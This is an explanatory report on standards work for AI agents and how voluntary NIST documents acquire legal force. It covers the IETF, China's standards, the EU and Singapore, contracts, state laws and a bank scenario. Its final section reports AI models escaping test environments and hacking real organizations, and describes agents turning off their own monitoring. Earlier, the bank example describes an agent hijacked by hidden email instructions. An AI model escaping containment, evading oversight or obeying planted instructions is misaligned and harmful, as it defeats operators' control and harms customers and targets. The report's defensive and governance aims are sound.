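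The IETF has no member countries, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. It is usually faster than standards bodies with member countries, but its process still takes time. *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter of a new IETF working group called DAWN, was approved on October 22. Under an August draft of the charter, the group was due to submit its protocol for final review in December 2027.

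US policy lets industry lead because companies know the technology and decide whether to build it into their products. The law that directs federal agencies to use voluntary standards also directs them to help write those standards, since agencies will later buy and depend on the results. Under Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy, agency staff take part as equals and avoid dominating a committee.

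The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, while China's member, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), is a government agency. A committee made up largely of companies works out the US position on AI, so NIST can't decide that position alone. NIST wants the United States to lead in international bodies, and that depends on companies being willing to pay engineers to attend meetings for years.

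### What each body is working on

So many groups have started work on agents that the IETF scheduled a session in March 2026 to list and coordinate them, according to the Internet Society (2026).

| Body | Work relevant to agents | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, DAWN | Finding an agent's address and basic public details | Charter approved October 2026 |
| IETF, Web Bot Auth | Letting automated programs prove their identity to websites | Group formed October 2025 |
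| IETF, "agentproto" proposal | Keeping track of long tasks that involve several agents | Debated July 2026 |
| W3C community group | Identity, discovery and messages between agents on the web | Early documents |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | AI in general, including a proposal on testing generative AI | Proposal announced April 2026 |
| ITU focus group | Trust and identity for people and agents | Launched July 2026 |
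| CEN and CENELEC | Standards to support the EU's AI Act | Drafting |
| ETSI | Security requirements for AI systems in general | First version published 2025 |

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. DAWN's narrow task supports this view. If Ruth's assistant needs a travel agent, DAWN's protocol would let it look up the agents at a travel company's domain and how to reach them. A2A's Agent Cards could then describe what each agent does. DAWN's charter rules out searching the wider internet, ranking the results and deciding whom to trust.

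The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group deals with a problem close to the one a dentist faces in telling a patient's agent from a scalper's script. *WG Action* (2025) announced the group, whose charter requires it to consider the extra burden on websites and the effects on the web's openness.

The agentproto proposal overlaps with existing protocols. Its supporters wanted a new layer that tracks a task as it passes between agents, companies and types of media. If a traveler says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight," the cancellation has to reach only the right agents. But MCP was about to drop sessions, and A2A already numbers its tasks and groups related ones. One participant asked why the people behind those protocols would rebuild them on top of an IETF layer.

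The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a show of hands of 154 to 51 for forming a working group and another of 124 to 38 against the scope in its proposed charter. While 137 people said they would write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols. The organizers added the question about implementation during the session, and 40 people had no opinion, but it is a bad sign that far more people offered to work on the drafts than to implement the protocols. The idea has survived, since DAWN's October charter lists agentproto among the groups to coordinate with.

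In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an organizer of an earlier meeting argued that standards from an open body usually spread further than a single vendor's. MCP is a counterexample, because it spread widely while Anthropic still controlled it. An open body may be more useful for questions that no single vendor can settle, such as how agents prove their identity when their owners don't know each other.

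Two of the other efforts are at an even earlier stage. The W3C group covers how agents recognize and find one another, with hotel booking as one example, but W3C community groups can't issue official W3C standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, set up its focus group to keep agents identifiable and under human control. ITU focus groups prepare material for later standards but don't approve standards themselves.

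SC 42 has more experience, but agents are not yet prominent in the work of its parent committee, JTC 1. The committee's listed highlights from its May meeting include the metaverse, brain-inspired computing and 3D printing, but none concerns agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies, and ETSI covers telecommunications and digital technology. Once the European Commission has accepted a CEN or CENELEC standard for the AI Act, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way.

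### China's standards and the claim of dominance

NIST says it wants to "maintain" leadership on agents at international standards bodies, which implies that the United States already leads. In its brief on the initiative, the think tank FDD describes the same bodies as "forums Chinese entities often dominate" but gives no evidence for this.

The evidence on U.S. influence over international AI standards is mixed. ANSI manages JTC 1 and, according to ISO, runs SC 42's secretariat. A secretariat organizes the work and doesn't control the votes, but holding it shows that the United States isn't shut out. But 南方网's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), a report on a Guangdong news site, says China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards. The country that leads a draft can shape it, although other members have to approve the result.

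Five of the eight people who presented the proposal at the agentproto session worked for Huawei, Alibaba or China Mobile, according to the provisional affiliations in the minutes. The others came from Cisco and Nokia. Participants then rejected the proposed scope. Chinese companies put a lot of effort into these meetings, but this small example shows that leading a proposal doesn't necessarily let them control the outcome.

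China has moved faster at home. On June 26, 2026, SAC announced seven documents on connecting agents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series, together with a domestic protocol called the Agent Interconnection Protocols. The seven documents are voluntary "guiding technical documents", which China uses to build agreement quickly in new fields. More than 70 companies helped write them under the guidance of the industry ministry (MIIT), according to its *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). The ministry says that no consensus has formed around MCP and A2A and that they don't fully meet industry's needs.

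Four of the seven parts cover mostly the same topics as those two protocols and DAWN: how agents describe themselves, find one another, communicate and use tools. The biggest difference is in identity. A registration provider verifies an agent, then opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Agents must authenticate each other before they work together.

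This would help a dentist who receives a request from an unknown agent, because the dentist could trace the code to a registered agent. But the code wouldn't prove that a patient had sent the agent. The registration provider would also have great power, since it could cut an agent off from every business that requires the code by suspending it.

SAC plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after trials. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a briefing from Europe's standards expert in China, warns that every agent operating there may then need a Chinese identifier. It also says China is highly likely to propose its protocols to ISO, IEC and the ITU.

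There is already a hint of this at the IETF. In May, Sun, Zhang and colleagues from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei posted a draft there, *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (2026). It divides the system into an "Agent Domain" and an "Interconnection Services Domain", nearly the same terms MIIT uses for the national standards. But anyone can post such a draft, and it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it.

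### How other governments approach agents

China's broader policy of May 8, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full, sorts agents by risk. Regulators may require filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, while office and entertainment agents rely more on self-assessment and industry rules. The policy also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transportation, media and public security. It outlines the kind of tiered risk framework that FDD had urged NIST to create eleven weeks earlier so that the United States could compete with China "on its own terms".

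Singapore announced its framework for agents on January 22, 2026, almost four weeks before NIST launched its initiative. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, gives voluntary, practical guidance to organizations that deploy agents. It recommends that they decide in advance what an agent may access, assign responsibility to particular people, test and monitor the agent, and train its users. Conventus Law advises organizations to review their agents against the framework, look for gaps, and update their policies and training.

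The framework's advice on human approval is more useful than a general call for a "human in the loop". It says organizations should require approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and then check that the approval still works by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. If a reviewer approves 400 payments in a row at two seconds each, the company can tell that the reviewer isn't checking them. The framework also warns that employees may lose the skills they would need if the agent stopped working, like the payroll clerks in the earlier example.

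The European Union has binding rules, but it didn't write them specifically for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, which have no separate category. For instance, the Act's bans on harmful manipulation apply to agents, and a model's autonomy and access to tools can help determine whether it counts as a systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

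Since August 2, 2026, developers must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI agent, unless it is obvious. AAIF, the foundation that oversees MCP and A2A, points out that this duty doesn't cover an agent that talks only to other machines. Ruth's assistant would have to identify itself as an AI to a human hotel clerk, but not to the hotel's agent.

Companies now have more time to meet the Act's strictest requirements, which apply to high-risk uses. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a change to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of those requirements were due to apply. They now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the supporting standards were late.

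| | Written for agents? | Legal force | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's initiative | Yes | Voluntary | Still under discussion |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | Voluntary | Approve high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| EU AI Act | No, but it covers them | Binding, with high-risk rules still to come | Oversight doesn't exempt a high-risk system |
| China's policy and standards | Yes | Mixed, with some mandatory standards planned | Users keep the final decision |

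Singapore's framework treats human approval as one of the main ways to reduce risk. But under the EU's draft guidelines, according to Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, because that depends on the system's purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would still be high-risk even if a manager approved every choice. The EU's position is safer if reviewers tend to approve whatever they see, but it gives companies less legal incentive to supervise agents well.

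### Does leading in standards bring an advantage?

A country that leads in writing standards could gain in three ways. Its companies might have products ready when a standard comes out, they might own patents that everyone else has to license, or its government might require a domestic standard that foreign competitors would have to adapt to.

The first is plausible, but neither NIST nor FDD offers evidence of how much it is worth. The new agent models FDD mentions from Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu show that Chinese companies compete in agents, but not that standards help them win. FDD also notes that Alibaba designs products to work with Western agents, which suggests that the company expects to earn more from connecting to them than from keeping them out.

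Patents matter less for MCP and A2A than they did for mobile phones, because anyone, including Chinese competitors, can use both protocols for free. NIST promised in its launch notice to spread the benefits of agents "across the world", and open protocols are better suited to that aim than to achieving dominance.

Compulsory standards are the most direct way to gain an advantage, but they can fail. In 2003 China announced that it would require wireless devices sold there to use its own security standard, WAPI. It suspended the requirement the next year after US objections, and ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006. China's market for agents may give it more leverage now, but that leverage comes from the market's size and China's power to regulate it, and leading an international standards committee wouldn't add much.

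The security argument is also weaker than it sounds. Experts anywhere can inspect an open protocol, and its safety depends more on its design and testing than on which country it came from. Whoever controls a compulsory registry, however, could disable a foreign company's agents. The United States couldn't prevent that inside China by winning more votes at ISO.

Geopolitechs warns that incompatible American and Chinese systems would fragment AI as national controls have fragmented the internet. For the protocols themselves, the extra work looks manageable. In the earlier example of 20 agents and 30 tools, supporting two protocols everywhere would take 100 implementations instead of 50, still far fewer than 600 custom connectors. A gateway could also translate messages between the two protocols.

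Identity would be harder to bridge. A gateway can translate a request like "book a flight to Denver", but it can't give an American agent a Chinese registration code or make a Chinese provider accept an American company's credentials. For that, governments or registration providers would have to recognize one another's identity checks. Geopolitechs suggests that the two countries at least agree on the basics, including permissions and logs that let investigators trace an agent's actions.

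## What do voluntary NIST documents mean for a company's legal duties?

The AI Agent Standards Initiative doesn't create any legal duties by itself. A NIST document gains legal force only when someone with more power uses it, such as a government buyer who writes it into a contract or a court that consults it to decide whether a company was careful enough. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that the initiative's work is not binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence bank supervisors and government buyers. Each of these routes has precedents, mostly from cybersecurity.

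### Federal contracts

The Defense Department offers the clearest precedent for how a voluntary NIST document can become binding. NIST's SP 800-171 is a set of security requirements for organizations outside the government that hold sensitive government information. Most companies that handle such information for the department have to follow it because their contracts require it. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that included misreporting its compliance. The company had scored itself 104 out of 110, and a consultant later scored it at −142. Its liability came from the contracts and a law against false claims for payment, not from NIST.

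The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has proposed something similar for AI. The first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to produce, on request, system documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). It would also have made contractors responsible for AI suppliers that never signed the contract, as Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) points out. A company selling the government a help-desk agent might therefore have needed documentation from the developer of the underlying model. Holland & Knight (2026) expected that contractors would have to renegotiate terms with their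 vendors.

Industry objected, and GSA released a revised draft on June 17. According to PilieroMazza (2026), the revised draft applies only where a large language model will process government data, but its requirements are more detailed and easier to enforce. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protections for contractors, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before GSA ends a contract for cause. GSA issued this version for comment too, and a proposed clause isn't binding until it appears in a contract.

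### State laws that credit a NIST framework

Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense in data breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as NIST SP 800-53. Texas and Colorado both tried something similar for AI, with different results.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). It bans a short list of uses, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage crime. The state attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

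Under Texas's AI law, a company isn't liable for a violation if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The profile supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Baker Botts lists compliance with a framework as a defense in its own right, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* ties it to a violation the company discovered itself, which is closer to the text. On that reading, a company with an excellent NIST program probably gets no help from this provision if the attorney general finds the violation first. A company that discovers a violation through simulated attacks or someone's complaint can use the defense without following any framework. Following NIST's guidance therefore protects a company less than the phrase "safe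 harbor" suggests.

Enforcement in Texas may get stricter. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the state has a new attorney general and governor, who have both pledged to regulate industry more.

Colorado's 2024 AI act gave companies more credit for following NIST's framework. Companies using AI for important decisions had to take reasonable care, and they could demonstrate it with a risk management program consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). But Colorado never implemented that act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, doesn't mention NIST's framework. It replaces the old defenses with a 60-day period to fix violations, which the attorney general can refuse to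 companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. In late October, banking and technology groups were still asking for changes to the proposed rules and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

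#### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these efforts and reports that none had become a statute by November 29.

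Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a duty could make NIST's documents more important, since courts would need some way to judge whether a company had taken enough care.

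The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but keep state rules for companies that use AI. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Even if the bill passes, it may not protect a lender that ignored Colorado's act.

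### Bank supervisors

Supervisors can make voluntary guidance matter without turning it into a rule. In 2024 the council that coordinates federal bank examiners announced that it would retire its cybersecurity assessment tool and pointed banks to several replacements, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A bank could choose another framework but had to be able to explain that choice to an examiner.

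Supervisors have mostly left banks to work out the details for AI agents. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or that a bank misuses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) says this leaves bankers to sort out the problems themselves.

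Banks still need controls for agents despite the exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's commentary, quotes the next sentence of the guidance, which tells banks to choose controls for excluded tools through their own risk management. A bank that starts from a NIST document at least has a method it can show an examiner.

### What counts as reasonable care

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway. A company that lets an agent send money unchecked can't rely on the fact that its competitors do the same.

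Two later cases are closer to the problem of agents and payments. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves had taken about $589,000 from a construction company's account. An appeals court considered bank supervisors' guidance on online banking and found the bank's security procedures commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another court used the same guidance in ruling for a bank whose customer had turned down two-person approval of payments. Both cases applied commercial payment law, not negligence law, but the courts used the guidance to judge whether a bank had been careful enough. Courts could use NIST's documents on agents the same way.

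NIST's work can also help people making legal claims against a company. After CAISI's hijacking tests of January 2025, a company that gives an agent access to payments will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen a hijacking. Its position will be even worse if it publicly claimed to follow a NIST framework but didn't.

Goodwin expects Colorado's new act to encourage the governance measures it no longer requires. In discrimination cases, the act divides liability between an AI system's developer and the company using it according to their relative fault, so each has a reason to keep records showing that it took care. Goodwin's expectation seems right for large companies with lawyers on staff, but a small company may notice only that the requirement is gone.

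### Contracts and insurance

Private contracts can make NIST documents binding on companies that never deal with the government. The Defense Department's clause, for example, requires contractors to pass its terms on to subcontractors that handle the sensitive information, so a small machine shop may have to follow SP 800-171 to keep a customer. A bank can require an agent's vendor to maintain particular SP 800-53 controls. If the vendor doesn't, the bank can sue for breach of contract.

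Colorado's new act voids contract clauses that protect developers or users of AI from liability for their own discriminatory decisions, so Holland & Knight (2026) says companies should review their AI vendor contracts immediately. The act still allows companies to buy insurance against such claims.

Insurers can also make a voluntary practice a condition of coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication on its application. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer that asks about payment limits or agent logs could likewise sue to cancel the policy of a company that answers inaccurately.

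According to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in coverage. The gaps matter more than the percentage, which is hard to interpret without the starting number, probably a small one. A policy written with intruders in mind may not cover a loss if an agent with valid credentials sends money to a thief, so a company should ask its insurer directly whether it would pay in that case.

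### Which documents a company can use now

NIST has already finished several documents that apply to agents, though it didn't write them specifically for agents. The AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, organizes risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It helps managers assign responsibility and work out what could go wrong, but it doesn't specify how large a payment an agent should be able to make.

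SP 800-53 is much more specific, with more than 1,000 security and privacy controls and enhancements. SP 800-218A, from 2024, extends NIST's guide to secure software development to generative AI models. It covers practices such as checking training data for poisoning and protecting a model's files. A lender that buys its agent can use SP 800-218A mainly to decide what to ask the vendor. NIST's zero trust and digital identity guidelines are also ready to use.

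#### How an overlay for agents would work

An organization that uses SP 800-53 normally starts with a baseline, a standard set of controls chosen by whether a system's failure would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay starts from the same baseline, but its writers can add or remove controls, explain how each one applies, and fill in the blanks that SP 800-53 leaves for organizations. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes the result as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance.

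One of those blanks is in control AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organization decide which ones. The additions in this table are invented, because NIST hasn't published any text for agents.

| Existing control | What it requires | What an overlay might add for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Only the access needed for assigned tasks | The agent may pay approved accounts but not add new ones |
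| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two approvals for actions the organization lists | List payments over $10,000, and don't count another agent as an approver |
| AU-3, content of audit records | What happened, when, where and who was involved | Record the model version and the text the agent had read |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Checking a change's effects on security before making it | Repeat hijacking tests before switching to a new model |

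A company could write all of this for itself today, but with NIST's version, a bank, its vendor and its examiner could refer to the same list. An overlay for several agents would need more, such as rules on which agent may delegate to which and how to keep the original user's limits attached to the request.

NIST has not published either agent overlay, even as a draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the single-agent and multi-agent versions as "proposed use cases". NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. Digital Health Insights reported at the time that NIST expected to release a first draft overlay for comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST instead posted an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a model that estimates a borrower's chance of default. The project page's latest update,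 on October 20, announced only a new name.

### A lender whose agent can move money

Suppose a federally insured bank with $8 billion in assets lends in Colorado and Texas. Its AI agent reads loan files and customers' emails, pays out approved loans, and recommends whether to grant requests for higher credit limits. An employee makes the final decision on those requests.

#### What already binds the bank

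Most of the bank's duties are older than AI agents. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers from their accounts, and state commercial law covers business accounts like Patco's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the bank to tell rejected applicants its reasons or how to get them, and an agent's recommendation doesn't count as a reason. The bank also has to protect customers' financial information and watch for money laundering. These duties apply whether a clerk or an agent does the work.

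Colorado's act will add to the bank's legal duties from January 1. The agent's payout of a loan the bank has already approved probably falls outside the act, because it doesn't influence who gets credit or on what terms. But the act covers the agent's recommendations on credit limits, even if an employee makes the final decision, as long as the recommendation is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bank has to tell customers beforehand that it uses such a system, which it can do with a prominent public notice.

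If the bank refuses a request, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the agent's role in plain language. It also has to explain how the customer can correct wrong information and ask for human review, which the bank must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and can't simply default to the agent's output. A credit notice the bank already sends under federal law can serve as this explanation if it contains everything Colorado requires.

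When a bank uses AI to deny a loan, Colorado's amended AI act lets the customer ask for the types, categories and sources of personal data used, and the bank has to tell them how to request the data itself. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a broader duty to show customers all the data the AI used. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so a payment the agent holds as suspicious would probably not trigger these duties.

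If the bank expanded to California, the quality of its human review would matter even more. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's new rules, which also start on January 1, cover only systems that replace human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if an employee understands the system's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so approving whatever the agent recommends wouldn't count.

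Texas requires less of this bank because the state's act treats a federally insured institution as complying with its discrimination ban if it follows all banking laws. The bank therefore has little need for the NIST defense there. A lender without federal deposit insurance can't use that provision, so it has more reason to care about the defense.

#### How NIST documents could help after a loss

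Suppose the bank has approved a $38,000 loan for a kitchen renovation, and an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to pay the money into a different account. If the agent follows them, the customer doesn't receive the money, and the bank has to show that it was careful.

If the agent could change account details by itself, NIST paperwork wouldn't help the bank much, because it would mostly be evidence that the bank had read about least privilege and ignored it. The bank would be in a better position if a separate program had blocked payments to new accounts until an employee phoned the customer, and the attacker had fooled the employee too. The bank could then show that it identified the risk under the AI Risk Management Framework, chose suitable SP 800-53 controls, and asked its vendor about the practices in SP 800-218A. A court might still find that the bank should have done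 more, but the bank could explain each of its choices.

#### What records to keep

| Record | What it could help the bank show |
|---|---|
| The agent's owner, permissions and payment limits, with dates | Who was responsible, and what the agent could do that day |
| The risk assessment, the edition of each NIST document used, and the reasons for rejecting any control | The bank considered the risk before the loss |
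| For each payment, the request, the text the agent read, its tool calls, the model version and any approval | Whether an attacker, an employee or the model caused the error |
| Results of hijacking tests, including tests after updates | The controls worked when the bank last checked |
| Reviewers' decisions, and how often they overruled the agent | Human review was real |
| Notices to customers, and their requests for corrections or review | The bank met Colorado's requirements |

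Colorado requires companies to keep, for at least three years after each decision, the records they need to demonstrate compliance. Its examples of such records include version identifiers and change logs, so the bank should make sure its contract entitles it to get them from the vendor. The bank may want to keep payment records longer, depending on how long customers have to sue.

A customer's lawyers can usually demand these records too. A risk assessment that describes a serious weakness the bank never fixed could be the best evidence against the bank. The bank should still write assessments, but it should also record who fixed each weakness or why the bank accepted it.

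### Whether to act early

Pillsbury advised financial institutions to engage early, while they could still shape standards that may later affect purchasing and supervision. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) gives similar advice about the identity concept paper, because comments on it could influence future compliance expectations. Both firms offered to help clients write comments, so the advice was also marketing. But commenting costs a company fairly little and doesn't commit it to anything. The comment deadlines have passed, but the NCCoE still accepts feedback on agent identity.

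Building products or contracts around a draft is riskier. A company that designed its whole program to earn Colorado's NIST credit would have lost the credit before it could use it. A contractor that renegotiated its supplier agreements to match GSA's March clause would have had to reopen them in June.

Waiting also has drawbacks, and for the bank they are greater. If it postpones its controls until NIST publishes an agent overlay, the agent will move money without them for an unknown time, while the bank's existing duties still apply. The bank should now put in place the measures that any sensible later version would keep, such as separate credentials, narrow permissions, payment limits outside the model, and good logs. Drafts are still worth reading for risks the bank has missed, but matching a draft's exact wording isn't a reason to buy a product.

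Contracts should name a particular edition, such as SP 800-53 Revision 5, so that both sides know what they have promised. The Texas defense refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile, so a company relying on that defense has to watch for updates. If the bank labels its controls with SP 800-53's numbers, it can compare them line by line with an agent overlay when NIST publishes one.

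## What has NIST delivered, and can the process keep pace with agents?

Nearly ten months after NIST launched the initiative, its clearest finished product is NIST AI 800-5, a May analysis of responses to NIST's request for information. Most of the rest is drafts, blog posts and plans. In February, NIST promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months ahead. It set dates for collecting comments and holding listening sessions, but not for finishing guidelines.

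| What NIST announced or invited in February | What had appeared by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on agent security | NIST AI 800-5, an analysis of the answers | Final |
| Comments on agent identity | A summary of the comments and two posts on identity | Web page and blog posts, with no decision on a demonstration |
| Listening sessions on health care, finance and education | An invitation to apply | No results yet seen |
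| Concrete projects to help those sectors adopt agents | A project that officials mentioned in May | No documents yet seen |
| Gap analyses of existing standards | Nothing | Not yet seen |
| Voluntary guidelines | Two overlays for agents, listed as proposals | Not yet seen |
| Support for open protocols | NSF's call for proposals | Open, with no award for an agent protocol yet seen |
| Security evaluations | Results of the hijacking competition and a taxonomy of attacks | Published research and a draft |
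| Comparisons for consumers | Nothing | Not yet seen |

The table includes some work that may not be part of the initiative. For example, NIST didn't mention the initiative when it announced the draft taxonomy, which continues an older series.

NIST has collected views quickly but has been slow to decide what to do with them. Riggs and colleagues published their analysis ten weeks after comments closed, although CAISI had received more than 500 responses. Comments on agent identity closed on April 2, and eight months later the NCCoE still hadn't decided whether to build anything.

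The comparisons for consumers would probably help buyers most. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* quotes Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, who said in May that organizations adopting AI need to be able to judge "which is best for my use cases". The hijacking competition tested 13 models, so NIST has some of the data it needs. But it hasn't turned those results into a comparison a hospital could use to choose an agent, and developers have already replaced some of the models.

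### The listening sessions

CAISI planned virtual workshops in April 2026 on what prevents health care, finance and education organizations from adopting AI. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* asked applicants for the limited places to describe the barriers inside their own organizations in no more than a page. CAISI wanted examples of both failed and successful projects, and it especially wanted participants who buy AI systems, evaluate them or connect them to existing systems. On March 16, NIST extended the application deadline from March 20 to March 31, according to MeriTalk's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Input on Barriers to AI Adoption*.

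NIST doesn't appear to have published a summary of the sessions, a list of participants or a project based on them. On April 9, NIST's page still listed the applications as under review by CAISI. GovCIO Media reported in May that CAISI had a project to reduce barriers to agents in the same three sectors, so the work seems to have continued. But outsiders can't check NIST's analysis against the sessions, as they can with the comments it posted on agent security.

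Hospitals and schools were missing from the list of substantive comments on the January request. The sessions could have partly filled that gap. A hospital could explain that its records system has no safe way to give an agent limited access, but a patients' group would struggle to write a page about barriers to adoption inside its own organization, even if an agent's mistakes had harmed its members.

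### The October guidance on incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their AI models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. The lack of a firmer number suggests that the companies weren't monitoring their tests well enough.

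NIST, NSA and CISA responded on October 16 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its announcement, NSA (2026) encouraged every organization that uses AI to adopt the practices.

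The agencies don't present the guidance as part of the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Neither its introduction nor NSA's announcement mentions the initiative. The guidance and the initiative overlap in subject, but the initiative is mostly about getting businesses to adopt agents, while the guidance is for the companies that build the most capable ones.

#### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures, explicit or implicit, are meant to limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. It doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company or involve hacking, so an unauthorized payment can qualify.

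The new definition partly addresses Anthropic and Microsoft's complaint that older definitions don't fit harm caused by an authorized agent. Under it, the agency whose agent deleted 40,000 valid records instead of only duplicates probably had a control incident, because nobody told the agent to delete valid records and the task implied that it shouldn't.

A hijacking doesn't by itself count as a control incident, because the agencies treat text planted by an attacker as an instruction. If hidden text in an email makes a bank's agent send a customer's loan to a thief, for example, the bank has had an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The bank may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so it should be ready to treat the event as either kind of incident.

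NSA's announcement blurs the distinction by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A hijacking would usually fit that description. An agent that turned off its own monitoring during a test and did nothing else might not, although it would clearly count as a control incident under the guidance. Companies are better off using the guidance's definition.

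A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. Suppose a developer is about to test a purchasing agent in a simulated market, and an engineer discovers just before the test that the order form goes to a real supplier. No order has been placed, but the developer has learned that its checks on the test environment don't work. Recording near-misses takes little effort and can expose such weaknesses before they cause real incidents.

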